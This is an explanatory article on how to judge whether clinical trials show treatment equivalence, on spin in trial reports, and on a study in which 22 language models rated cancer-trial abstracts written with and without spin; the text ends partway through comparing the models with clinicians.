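# Do language models report differences between treatments where the evidence shows equivalence?

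## What it takes to show that two treatments are equivalent

Patients and doctors ask medical questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of those questions are about which treatment is best. Suppose a doctor offers a patient with depression a choice of two antidepressants, and the patient asks a chatbot which one is best. If large trials have compared the two drugs and found no difference that matters, the chatbot should answer that they work about equally well and that the patient can choose by side effects, price or convenience. If it names one as the better drug, it reports a difference that the trials did not find.

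There is some reason to expect language models to report differences between treatments that the evidence shows are equivalent. Reports of clinical trials often present a result that showed no difference as if the new treatment were better, a practice researchers call spin. Models are trained on these reports, and users ask for summaries of them. A model could repeat the distortion, add to it or correct it. It could also make the opposite mistake and tell a patient that two drugs are the same when the trials were too small to show whether they are. Distinguishing these cases requires a statistical standard for what a trial result supports.

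### The parts of a trial result

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap that is too big for luck points to the treatment. Before the trial begins, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one result they designed and sized the trial to test. For antidepressants it might be the response rate, the share of patients whose score on a symptom scale falls by at least half. Trials also measure many other outcomes, and some of those will favour the new drug by accident. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns engineers that people who report many measures tend to stress whichever one looks best.

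If 52% of patients respond to the new drug and 50% to the old one, the difference is +2 percentage points. Another group of patients would have given a slightly different number. One way researchers describe this uncertainty is with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally effective. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

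The confidence interval gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. In a large trial, the 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the observed difference would vary if the trial were repeated many times. About 95% of the intervals from those repetitions would contain the true difference. When the p-value is above 0.05, the result is nonsignificant and the 95% interval includes zero. Unlike the p-value alone, the interval also shows how large a difference the trial has not ruled out.

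### Why a nonsignificant result does not show equality

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a classic one-page note in the *BMJ*, objects to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is none. Its example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet: octreotide, a drug, and sclerotherapy, an injection that seals the veins. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but they had enrolled only 100 patients when a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. That is about the same chance as if there were no difference, so the nonsignificant p-value carried almost no information. The 95% confidence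 interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Small trials of this kind were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979 with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness. The mistake can also delay a good treatment. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five reached significance. The pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the individual trials had looked like failures.

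Two later heart trials illustrate the same point with larger numbers. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, classes trials by where the interval falls relative to the smallest benefit that would matter. For these two trials he sets that benefit at a 15% reduction, or a ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The STRENGTH trial of omega-3 fatty acids had a ratio of 0.99, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.09. IABP-SHOCK II, which tested a balloon pump in patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack, had a ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.17. The estimates are close and neither is significant, but STRENGTH's interval excludes a 15% benefit, while IABP-SHOCK II's includes everything from a 21% benefit to a 17% harm. Tanboga calls STRENGTH "neutral", his word for a result that excludes a meaningful difference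 in both directions, and IABP-SHOCK II inconclusive.

### Margins, and the three kinds of trial

No trial can show that a difference is exactly zero, since some tiny difference will always fit the data. Researchers can instead show that any difference is too small to matter, but they must state a margin beforehand, which is the largest difference that would still not matter. The margin cannot be calculated statistically. Experts in the field or regulators have to set it, as *baymedr*, a paper on software for these designs, points out. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of a standing rule for generic drugs, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original, in a measure of how the body takes up the drug, to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

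Most trials have a superiority design. The researchers expect one treatment to do better, start from the hypothesis of no difference and look for evidence against it. Failing to find any does not show that the treatments are equal. The trial may have missed a difference, for example because it had too few patients or a poor measure of the outcome.

An equivalence trial aims to show that the difference between two treatments lies within the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority trial aims to show only that the new treatment is not worse than its comparator by more than the margin, and it suits a new treatment that is cheaper, safer or easier to take. If C is the success rate on the comparator, T the rate on the new treatment and M the margin, the researchers try to reject the hypothesis that C − T is at least M. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*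 describes this as a one-sided equivalence test, which needs fewer participants for the same power.

If the margin is too wide, a non-inferiority trial can pass a drug that is worse than placebo. Suppose the old drug beats placebo by 8 points and the margin is 10 points. A new drug that is 9 points worse than the old one could then pass, even though it is worse than placebo. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* therefore recommends a margin smaller than the old drug's advantage over placebo, taken at the lower end of the 95% interval from earlier trials.

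A trial can find no significant difference between two treatments and still fail to show that one is non-inferior to the other. *Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery* compared two treatments for problem drinking, a mutual-help group alone and the same group plus a web application. No difference between the two came near significance. The trial also tested non-inferiority, with a margin of −3.12 on its measure of abstinence. The combined treatment did worse by 3.32, with a 90% interval from −11.78 to +5.13. The interval includes both zero and deficits more than three times the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

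### The two one-sided tests

Researchers usually show equivalence with the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). Unlike in an ordinary test, they start by assuming that a difference large enough to matter exists, then try to reject that assumption once for each direction.

In both tests, d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error and Δ is the margin. The first test calculates how many standard errors d lies above the lower limit of the margin, (d + Δ) / SE. The second does the same for the upper limit, (d − Δ) / SE, which is negative when d is below that limit. To show equivalence in a large trial at the 5% level, the researcher needs the first number to be above 1.645 and the second to be below −1.645, because a normal curve has 5% of its area beyond 1.645 on one side. The more familiar 1.96 leaves out 2.5% on each side. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists,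 explains the versions for smaller samples, which replace 1.645 with a slightly larger value from the t-distribution.

The link to the 90% interval follows from rearranging the two conditions:

- d − 1.645 × SE is above −Δ
- d + 1.645 × SE is below +Δ

Together, the two tests require the whole interval from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE to lie within the margin. That interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it is a 90% interval. In general, two one-sided tests at level α correspond to an interval of 100(1 − 2α)%. With each test at 5%, the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%. The true difference cannot be both below −Δ and above +Δ, so at most one of the two assumptions being tested is true, and the researcher has to reject both before claiming equivalence.

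Most trial reports give 95% intervals, which are a stricter test of equivalence than 90% intervals. A 95% interval is wider than a 90% interval from the same data, so if it fits inside the margin, the 90% interval does too.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many patients. Lakens calculates that, if the true difference is zero, a trial needs 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the margin is half a standard deviation, and 1,713 when it is a tenth. A margin of 5 percentage points is a tenth of a standard deviation when the response rate is near 50%.

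### Five results and one margin

Suppose five trials compare a new antidepressant with an old one, and before each trial the researchers set a margin of 5 percentage points in response rate. Positive numbers favour the new drug.

| Trial | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant? | Whole interval within ±5? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (−2 to +4) | No | Yes | Equivalence |
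| B | +3 (−6 to +12) | No | No | Nothing firm: inconclusive |
| C | +8 (+3 to +13) | Yes | No | The new drug is better |
| D | +2 (+0.5 to +3.5) | Yes | Yes | Equivalence, with a small real difference |
| E | −2 (−4.5 to +0.5) | No | Yes | Equivalence |

Trial A passes both one-sided tests. Its standard error is about 1.53, so the two test values are 6 / 1.53 = 3.9 and −4 / 1.53 = −2.6. The first is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645, as the tests require.

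Trial B's estimate of +3 is larger than trial A's, but its interval runs from a 6-point disadvantage for the new drug to a 12-point advantage, and either would matter to patients. A trial with about 240 patients per group would produce an interval this wide if response rates were near 50%. Even if a doctor who has to prescribe one of the drugs should choose the one more likely to be better, that would not make trial B evidence that the new drug works better.

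In trial C the new drug is better, and the best estimate of its advantage is larger than the 5-point margin. But the interval starts at +3, so the trial has not shown that the advantage exceeds the margin. A fair summary would be "The new drug works better, probably by enough to matter."

Trial D is the most likely to confuse readers because its result is both statistically significant and equivalent. Both can be true at once. Zero lies outside the interval, so the difference is probably real, but the whole interval lies inside the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by the researchers' standard. Tomek and colleagues note that this happens when large samples measure very small effects precisely. At response rates near 50%, trial D would have needed about 8,500 patients per group. One could object that if two drugs cost the same and have the same side effects, a patient might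 as well take the extra 2 points. That is reasonable, and patients do differ in what they count as important. To serve such a patient well, an answer should give the size of the difference and say that it is small, rather than just call the new drug "superior".

Trial E slightly favours the old drug, and its conclusion depends on the margin. With a margin of 4 points instead of 5, its interval would include both zero and a loss large enough to matter, so the result would be inconclusive. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could therefore choose the conclusion too. For this reason, Lakens recommends that an abstract claiming equivalence state the margin.

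Researchers could similarly change the result of a non-inferiority trial by choosing the confidence level after seeing the data. On the 95% intervals, the new drug is non-inferior in every trial except B, where the lower end is −6. The 90% interval for trial B runs from about −4.6 to +10.6, and its lower end is within the margin, so the drug would be non-inferior there too. Both levels are in use, so researchers have to fix the level in advance as well.

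### How Cochrane and GRADE put such results into words

An interval within the margin is reliable only if the trial was sound. If half the patients in both groups stopped taking their tablets, the drugs would look alike even if their effects differed. Doctors also seldom rely on one trial. They use systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question. The best-known publisher of these reviews is Cochrane, an international research organisation.

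Cochrane reviews rate the certainty of evidence with a method called GRADE. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out its four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) and the five domains that reviewers consider: flaws in how the trials were run, disagreement between trials, a poor match between the trials and the question, imprecision, and signs that some results were never published. Reviewers consider the width of the confidence interval under imprecision, one of the five domains.

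Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned these ratings into standard sentences, which they tested in workshops and in a survey of people who produce and use reviews. When high-certainty evidence shows a trivial effect or none, reviewers write "X results in little to no difference in outcome". At moderate certainty they add "probably" or "likely". At low certainty they write "may result in" or begin with "The evidence suggests". At very low certainty they write "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on outcome", or they can name a possible direction of effect before giving the same warning. In the survey, 20% of respondents found "little to no difference" unacceptable, compared with 35 to 40% for "does not reduce", though the final list allows both.

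Reviewers using the template choose the words for the size of an effect from the point estimate alone, and the width of the interval affects only the certainty rating. This matters when judging a summary against the template. Santesso and colleagues give two low-certainty examples on a quality-of-life scale where a gain of 1 point is important. An estimate of +0.3, with an interval from −1.8 to +2.3, becomes "may have little to no effect". An estimate of +1.5, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2, becomes "may increase quality of life". Both intervals include zero and an important gain, so both results are inconclusive by the definitions above. With a low certainty rating, reviewers would likewise write that Trial B's treatment "may result in little to no difference", since its estimate of +3 is below the margin.

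The Cochrane Handbook is stricter about unqualified claims. In its chapter *Reporting the review*, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) call it wrong to say that a treatment is no different from its comparator when the confidence interval includes the value for no effect, unless the interval is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful difference in either direction. The two pieces of guidance are compatible only if summaries keep the word "may". Shortening "may have little to no effect" to "has no effect" turns an inconclusive result into a claim of equivalence, and shortening "may increase" to "increases" turns it into a claim of benefit.

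### False difference and false equivalence

Those two slips are examples of the errors that matter most when a language model reports on treatments. A false difference is naming a better treatment when the evidence shows equivalence or is inconclusive. A chatbot makes this error if it recommends the new antidepressant as more effective on the basis of either trial A or trial B. A false equivalence is saying that the treatments are the same when the evidence is inconclusive or shows a difference that matters. "Both drugs work equally well" would be a false equivalence after trial B or after a trial whose whole interval lay above +5.

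A model can make either error on trial B, so inconclusive results are the hardest to report faithfully. A model that answered "no difference" to every question would be right about trials A and E but wrong about trial B, so a low rate of false differences does not by itself show that a model interprets the evidence correctly.

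## How trial authors overstate differences

Trial authors were publishing false differences and false equivalences long before chatbots existed. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) was the first systematic count of such reports. It defined spin as reporting that highlights a benefit of the new treatment despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distracts readers from the nonsignificant result. The definition does not include motive. Authors may spin a result through ignorance, through unconscious bias or on purpose, and a coder cannot tell which from the article alone.

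### The first count

Boutron and colleagues started from 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006. They kept the 72 that compared parallel groups of patients and had a clearly identified primary outcome with a p-value of 0.05 or more. The main result of such a trial does not justify saying that the new treatment works better. If the article still gives that impression, a coder can examine how it does so.

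Two readers examined each article with a standard form and recorded spin separately for each part. They found it in 13 titles (18%), in the results sections of 27 abstracts (38%) and in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%). In the main text they found it in 21 results sections (29%), 31 discussions (43%) and 36 conclusions (50%). Spin was most common in the abstract's conclusion, which a hurried reader is most likely to see. The conclusions of 17 abstracts (24%) dealt only with how effective the treatment was.

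### How a nonsignificant result comes to look like a benefit

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a published breast cancer abstract that illustrates several of the strategies, with the drugs' names masked as "treatment A" and "comparator B". The trial followed 400 women with advanced disease, and its primary outcome was time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio below 1 favours treatment A, so the data are compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression with treatment A to a 14% higher one. The trial's authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, with results "slightly favoring treatment A".

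They overstated the difference partly by stressing a secondary outcome. Among women whose tumours responded, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months on treatment A and 10.8 months on the comparator, and an analysis of this outcome using all patients was significant. The abstract did not mention the time to treatment failure, on which the drugs barely differed (ratio 0.96, interval 0.77 to 1.19). It also left out the proportion of patients who died, which was 35.4% on treatment A and 33.5% on the comparator.

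A favourable secondary outcome can easily arise by chance. Suppose two treatments are equal on ten unrelated outcomes. Each test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new one, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With twenty outcomes it is about 40%. Authors who never named a primary outcome have the most freedom to choose which result to emphasise. In *“Spin” in wound care research*, Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013) found 43 trials of treatments for leg, foot and pressure ulcers that named no primary outcome, with a median of nine outcomes in the main text. Of the 43 main texts, 32 reported at least one nonsignificant outcome, but only 12 of the abstracts did.

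Subgroups offer the same kind of choice, since authors can divide patients by age, sex, stage of disease or genetic markers. Subgroups are also smaller than the whole trial, so their results vary more by chance. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from myeloma, a blood cancer. In one trial, the difference in response rate was nonsignificant at an interim analysis, but the authors pointed to a "trend to higher response" in an exploratory subgroup, where the result was also nonsignificant (p = 0.1).

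Trial authors also overstate differences by reporting the change within one group instead of comparing the treatments. Suppose patients on a new antidepressant improve by 4 points on a symptom scale, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, and patients on the old drug improve by 3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.5. Only the first change is significant, and the authors write that the new drug "significantly improved symptoms". But the difference between the drugs is 1 point, with an interval from about −4 to +6, which is inconclusive on most views of how large a difference matters. Many patients with depression get better whatever they take, and the trial includes the second group to allow for that. This strategy is common where symptoms come and go. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that 40 out of 87 trials on ringing in the ears had conclusions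 focused on change within a group.

Authors can also claim equivalence. The breast cancer abstract called treatment A "as effective as" the comparator on the primary outcome but gave no margin. Unless a 26% lower rate of progression and a 14% higher one are both too small to matter, the result is inconclusive and the claim is a false equivalence. The claim is spin because it makes the new treatment look better than the trial showed. A drug that has failed to beat an established one can still sell if doctors believe it is just as good.

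*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that the most common kind of spin in abstract conclusions was an unsupported claim of equivalence or non-inferiority. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin and noted that several of those on trials with nonsignificant results had found the same. Of the 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies examined in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015), 13 claimed equivalence from a nonsignificant result and 7 claimed an effect from one.

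The choice of trial design may partly explain why authors overstate differences. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials With Nonsignificant Outcomes* suggests that some authors tested for superiority when a non-inferiority test might have succeeded. If doctors want to know whether a cheaper treatment is good enough, a superiority trial is a poor way to find out, and its authors will be tempted to answer the question anyway.

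Sometimes the spin is only in the wording. Singstock and colleagues found authors describing nonsignificant results as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement". In other trials, the authors attributed a disappointing result to flaws in the design. One team's drug combination did not significantly delay progression (hazard ratio 0.847, p = 0.477), but the team cited imbalances between the groups at the start and still called the regimen an important option.

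### Later counts, and why they differ

Researchers have since adapted the 2010 method to several specialties. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) covers trials from six leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (Chow, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers trials from five leading journals in that field. All the counts below except the one for myeloma cover only trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome.

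| Field | Part of the article | Trials with spin | Trials with unsupported equivalence claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care (Lockyer and colleagues) | Main text | 20 of 28 (71%) | 6 |
| Cardiovascular (Khan and colleagues) | Abstract | 53 of 93 (57%) | 9 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology (Chow and colleagues) | Whole article | 31 of 59 (53%) | 6 |
| Paediatric dentistry (Guo and colleagues) | Abstract | 40 of 51 (78%) | 12 |
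| Myeloma, all results (Singstock and colleagues) | Whole report | 25 of 71 (35%) | 5 |

Spin appears less common in myeloma trials than elsewhere, mostly because the overall figure includes many trials with significant primary outcomes, where researchers had less need of it. The primary outcome was significant in 46 of the 71 trials, and coders found spin in 9 of those. Of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, 14 (64%) had spin. Chiu and colleagues found the same pattern across fields. A median of 60.5% of abstracts had spin in surveys of superiority trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, compared with a median of 16.3% in two surveys of superiority trials in general.

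The measured rate of spin also depends on how it is defined. The tinnitus researchers found what they called actual spin in 75% of trials and potential spin in 85%. *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration* looked only at wording and found spin in 61 of 96 abstracts. The most common fault in those abstracts was calling a favourable result "significant" without giving a p-value or a confidence interval, which many readers would regard as merely careless reporting. Lazarus and colleagues also counted causal language and failure to report harms, and found spin in 107 of 128 abstracts.

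Some of the variation may be real. Within dentistry, Guo and colleagues cite rates from 62% in orthodontics to 85% in endodontics (root canal treatment). But the samples are small. The 95% interval for the cardiovascular rate runs from 47% to 67%, so the table cannot show whether heart specialists spin their results more than obstetricians do.

The evidence on whether industry funding leads to more spin is mixed. Khan and colleagues found no association between the two. In wound care, 8 of 9 industry-funded trials had spin in the conclusions of their abstracts, compared with 6 of 10 trials with non-profit funding. In myeloma, spin was more common in trials with non-profit funding (8 of 12) than in those with full or partial industry funding (14 of 54). Singstock and colleagues suspect that trials without company money are more often too small to reach significance, which leaves their authors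 with a nonsignificant result to explain. When Singstock's team adjusted for several features of the trials at once, only a significant primary outcome was clearly associated with less spin.

### Spin or legitimate interpretation?

All of these counts depend on coders' judgements of emphasis and tone. The coders mostly agree with one another. In the cardiovascular study, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the parts of the article. Two coders with the same instructions therefore apply them in much the same way, but they could both be wrong if the instructions define spin poorly. Guo and colleagues note that the field has no commonly accepted standard for classifying spin.

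Singstock and colleagues concede that some of the optimistic language they coded as spin may be genuine clinical interpretation. A specialist who calls a drug an important option after a nonsignificant trial may be thinking of patients who have few treatments left. The study's figures give this objection some support. The coders judged the conclusion consistent with the primary result in all but 8 of the 71 trials, so at least 17 of the 25 trials with spin had conclusions they considered consistent.

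Chow and colleagues tried to be fairer to authors. Their coders did not count significant secondary or subgroup results as spin if the authors clearly stated that the primary outcome was nonsignificant and did not use other findings to overshadow it. They still found spin in more than half of the articles.

The usual scheme counts any claim of equivalence after a nonsignificant superiority trial as spin, however narrow the confidence interval. But such a claim can be correct. The STRENGTH trial of omega-3 fatty acids was nonsignificant and its interval excluded a meaningful benefit, so authors would be right to report little or no difference after such a trial. The rule can be defended because superiority trials rarely come with an equivalence margin, and readers cannot trust one that authors choose afterwards. But a coder could still compare the interval with a margin from an independent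 source.

Counting only severe spin avoids part of the dispute. Boutron and colleagues also devised a grading in which spin is "high" when the conclusion does not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and does not call for further trials. Khan and colleagues found high spin in only 5 of 93 abstracts and low spin in 30. In wound care, 6 of 27 abstract conclusions had high spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled the surveys that used the grading and found high spin in 141 of 474 abstracts, or 30%. The headline rates of half or more therefore include many articles that favored their treatment but disclosed the nonsignificant result.

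### What spin does to readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial that tested whether clinicians recognise such overstatement. The 300 clinicians who took part all had research experience as trial authors, investigators or reviewers of grant applications.

The researchers selected 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Each trial had two arms, at least 100 patients and no significant result on any primary outcome, and each abstract overstated the benefit of the new treatment. They rewrote every abstract without this spin, keeping within 25 words of the original length. They removed the names of authors, journals and trials from both versions and masked the treatments, so clinicians could not rely on what they knew about a drug. Half of the clinicians read an abstract with spin and half read one without.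 None knew the hypothesis.

Each clinician answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average scores:

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A be beneficial to patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the methodology? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
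| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
| Would another trial of this treatment be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

Spin raised the perceived benefit of the treatment, the primary outcome, by 0.71 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to more than a point. The average ratings with and without spin were both well below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader of a spun abstract still doubted the treatment. Clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, perhaps because they noticed something wrong with the report, but they still thought somewhat better of the treatment. The differences in ratings of the study's importance and of interest in another trial were not significant, so the effect of spin on those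 ratings remains uncertain.

The rewritten abstracts are not perfectly neutral. In the breast cancer example, the new conclusion is that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B", but the interval includes a 26% lower rate of progression, so the trial did not establish this. "The trial did not show that treatment A was more effective" would have been more accurate. A reader who took the rewritten version to mean that the drugs were equal would still be misreading the evidence. This matters beyond the 2014 trial because researchers later used the same 30 pairs to test language models.

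Spin in abstracts reaches patients through the news, though most patients never see an abstract. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, traced 41 trials from the scientific article to the press release and on to news reports. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to a press release and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 without it, only 3 had a press release that introduced some, which the news items then repeated. The people who wrote the press releases and news items seldom added spin or removed it.

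*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) measured how such coverage affects the public. Each trial recruited 300 people from a large online health community and used news stories about a different type of research. Nearly all of the 900 participants were patients, and more than half said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health. Each participant read one news story about a drug, either as published, with only the identifying details removed, or in a version without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. Spin raised the rating from 5.8 to 7.5 for laboratory and animal studies and from 5.8 to 7.6 for early studies without randomisation. For large randomised trials, it raised the rating from 4.9 to 7.2, a difference of 2.3 points with an interval from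 1.4 to 3.2.

These effects are two to three times as large as the one in clinicians. Boutron and colleagues suggest that this is because clinicians have more practice interpreting research, news stories contain more spin than abstracts, and abstracts at least give readers the sample size and results. The design probably contributed too. When the researchers rewrote the stories to remove the spin, they also added cautions, such as that fewer than 10% of drugs in early clinical studies are eventually approved. Removing the spin alone might have changed the ratings less.

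## Twenty-two models read the same trials with and without spin

Yun and colleagues tested whether spin sways language models as it sways clinicians by giving 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial. Each pair describes the same study with and without spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the new treatment's benefit an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, while the clinicians' ratings differed by 0.71 points. Spin affected even the models that could recognise it when asked. The study is good evidence that spin affects how models judge a treatment, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret.

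### The models and the tasks

Seven of the models were general-purpose commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Eight were general-purpose models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3, and seven were downloadable models adapted for medicine. All date from 2024 or earlier.

Each model decided whether an abstract contained spin, rated the trial and its treatment, and wrote a plain-language summary. The researchers used a separate prompt for each task, and the rating prompt did not mention spin.

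### Detecting spin

Each model answered yes or no to whether an abstract contained spin. Its prompt included an explanation that authors can use spin to make a nonsignificant trial look favourable, for example by stressing a secondary outcome or a subgroup. Average accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, classifying 58 of the 60 abstracts correctly (0.97), followed by GPT-4o Mini at 0.85. The commercial models averaged 0.75, the general downloadable models 0.64 and the medical models 0.63, so adapting a model for medicine gave it no advantage here. The models that scored close to 0.50 gave the same answer for every abstract.

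Spin is probably harder to find in a journal than in this test. The prompt told the models what to look for, and the neutral abstracts are easy to recognize by their wording. In both pairs that Yun and colleagues print side by side, the rewritten conclusion is that the new treatment "was not more effective". Authors who want to promote a treatment seldom write that. A model could therefore score well by looking for such a sentence, without comparing the conclusion with the data.

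### Rating the treatment

For the rating task, the models answered the same five questions as the clinicians, one at a time, giving only a number for each. All 22 rated the treatment as more beneficial when the abstract had spin, and each model's rating rose by more than the clinicians' 0.71 points. The smallest shift was 1.24 points, for BioMedGPT 7B, and the largest was 6.05, for AlpaCare 7B. Both are small medical models that sometimes failed to return a valid score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each shifted by 2.50 points and GPT-4o by 3.13. Larger models sometimes shifted more than smaller ones, as with Llama 3, where the 70-billion-parameter version shifted by 4.40 points and the 8-billion-parameter version by 2.20.

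The human estimate is imprecise, but 21 of the 22 models shifted by more than 1.35 points, the upper end of its interval.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, yet spin still raised its benefit ratings by 2.50 points. Yun and colleagues found that the six models with detection accuracy above 0.80 were also generally more susceptible to spin than the clinicians.

The most likely explanation is that the models did not check for spin unless the prompt told them to. To discount an author's conclusion, a reader has to find the primary outcome and notice that it doesn't match the conclusion. The detection prompt directs a model to do this. With the rating prompt, the model only has to rate whether the treatment would benefit patients, and it must give a number before it can work through the evidence. Clinicians, who gave the trials with spin lower marks for rigour, showed a milder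 version of the same split.

A model might also recognise the spin and still have some reason to give a higher rating, because the abstract with spin often contains better results.

### The paired abstracts contain different data

One of the trials tested a way of finding precancerous changes in the cervix. Doctors examined women with abnormal smear results using colposcopy (inspecting the cervix under magnification), either alone or with an "intervention A". They correctly found precancerous changes in 21.8% of the women who had both (238 of 1,090) and 19.9% of those who had colposcopy alone (218 of 1,096), with a p-value of 0.143.

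The version with spin leaves out this overall result. It reports instead on women with mildly abnormal smears, whose rates were 14.4% and 11.4% (p = 0.035), and concludes that the intervention gives a "clinically meaningful increase" in detection for these women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading this version and 3 after the neutral one.

Some of that 4-point shift is reasonable, because a reader who sees only a favourable subgroup result has more reason to think the intervention works than one who sees the nonsignificant overall result. But a careful reader would also be suspicious, because the authors give no figure for all the women together and their p-value of 0.035 is one-sided. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.07, which is not significant.

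The breast cancer abstracts also differ in their data. The original, which has the spin, reports that tumours shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks in 42.2% of patients on treatment A and 36.1% on the comparator. For the neutral version, the 2014 researchers removed these figures and the median durations of response, and added the death rates and the nonsignificant result for time to treatment failure. The version with spin therefore presents more favourable numbers, even to a model that ignores the wording.

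*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) provides separate evidence that missing data can mislead a model. OpenAI's o1 classified cancer trials by whether they had met their primary outcome. When it read only the conclusions of the abstracts, it mistook 10 unsuccessful trials for successful ones, though it classified them correctly from the full abstracts. In 6 of the 10, the conclusion omitted the primary outcome.

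### Neither conclusion matches the interval

The neutral version is not always a reliable standard, even where both versions contain the same result. The original breast cancer abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, while the rewritten abstract concludes that it was "not more effective". Both statements could be true only if the two treatments were exactly equal, which no trial can show.

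The hazard ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data support neither statement. An accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not establish which drug delays progression longer.

The neutral conclusion of the colposcopy abstract has the same fault. The counts imply a 95% interval of about −1.5 to +5.3 percentage points for the overall difference. The trial did not show that adding the intervention helped, but it also did not rule out an improvement of several points.

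If a model rates treatment A at 7 after reading "at least as effective" and at 3 after reading "not more effective", the 7 may be too high, the 3 may be too low, or both. Yun and colleagues measured the distance between the two scores, so the 3.38-point gap shows that the models are inconsistent but not which of their answers are further from the evidence.

The benefit question also has no correct answer. Treatment A was fulvestrant and the comparator was anastrozole, another hormonal drug for breast cancer. A drug that works about as well as an effective one does benefit patients, so a high score could be right even though the trial found no advantage. Robertson, Osborne and colleagues (2003), in *Fulvestrant versus anastrozole for the treatment of advanced breast carcinoma*, combined two trials of these drugs, with 851 women in total, and concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective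 as anastrozole. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both trials were designed to show superiority and the researchers applied the non-inferiority test retrospectively.

### Comparing models with clinicians

Each clinician read one abstract, while each model rated all 60. This makes the human estimate less precise but does not make it smaller. A more serious problem is that models and people may use the scale differently.

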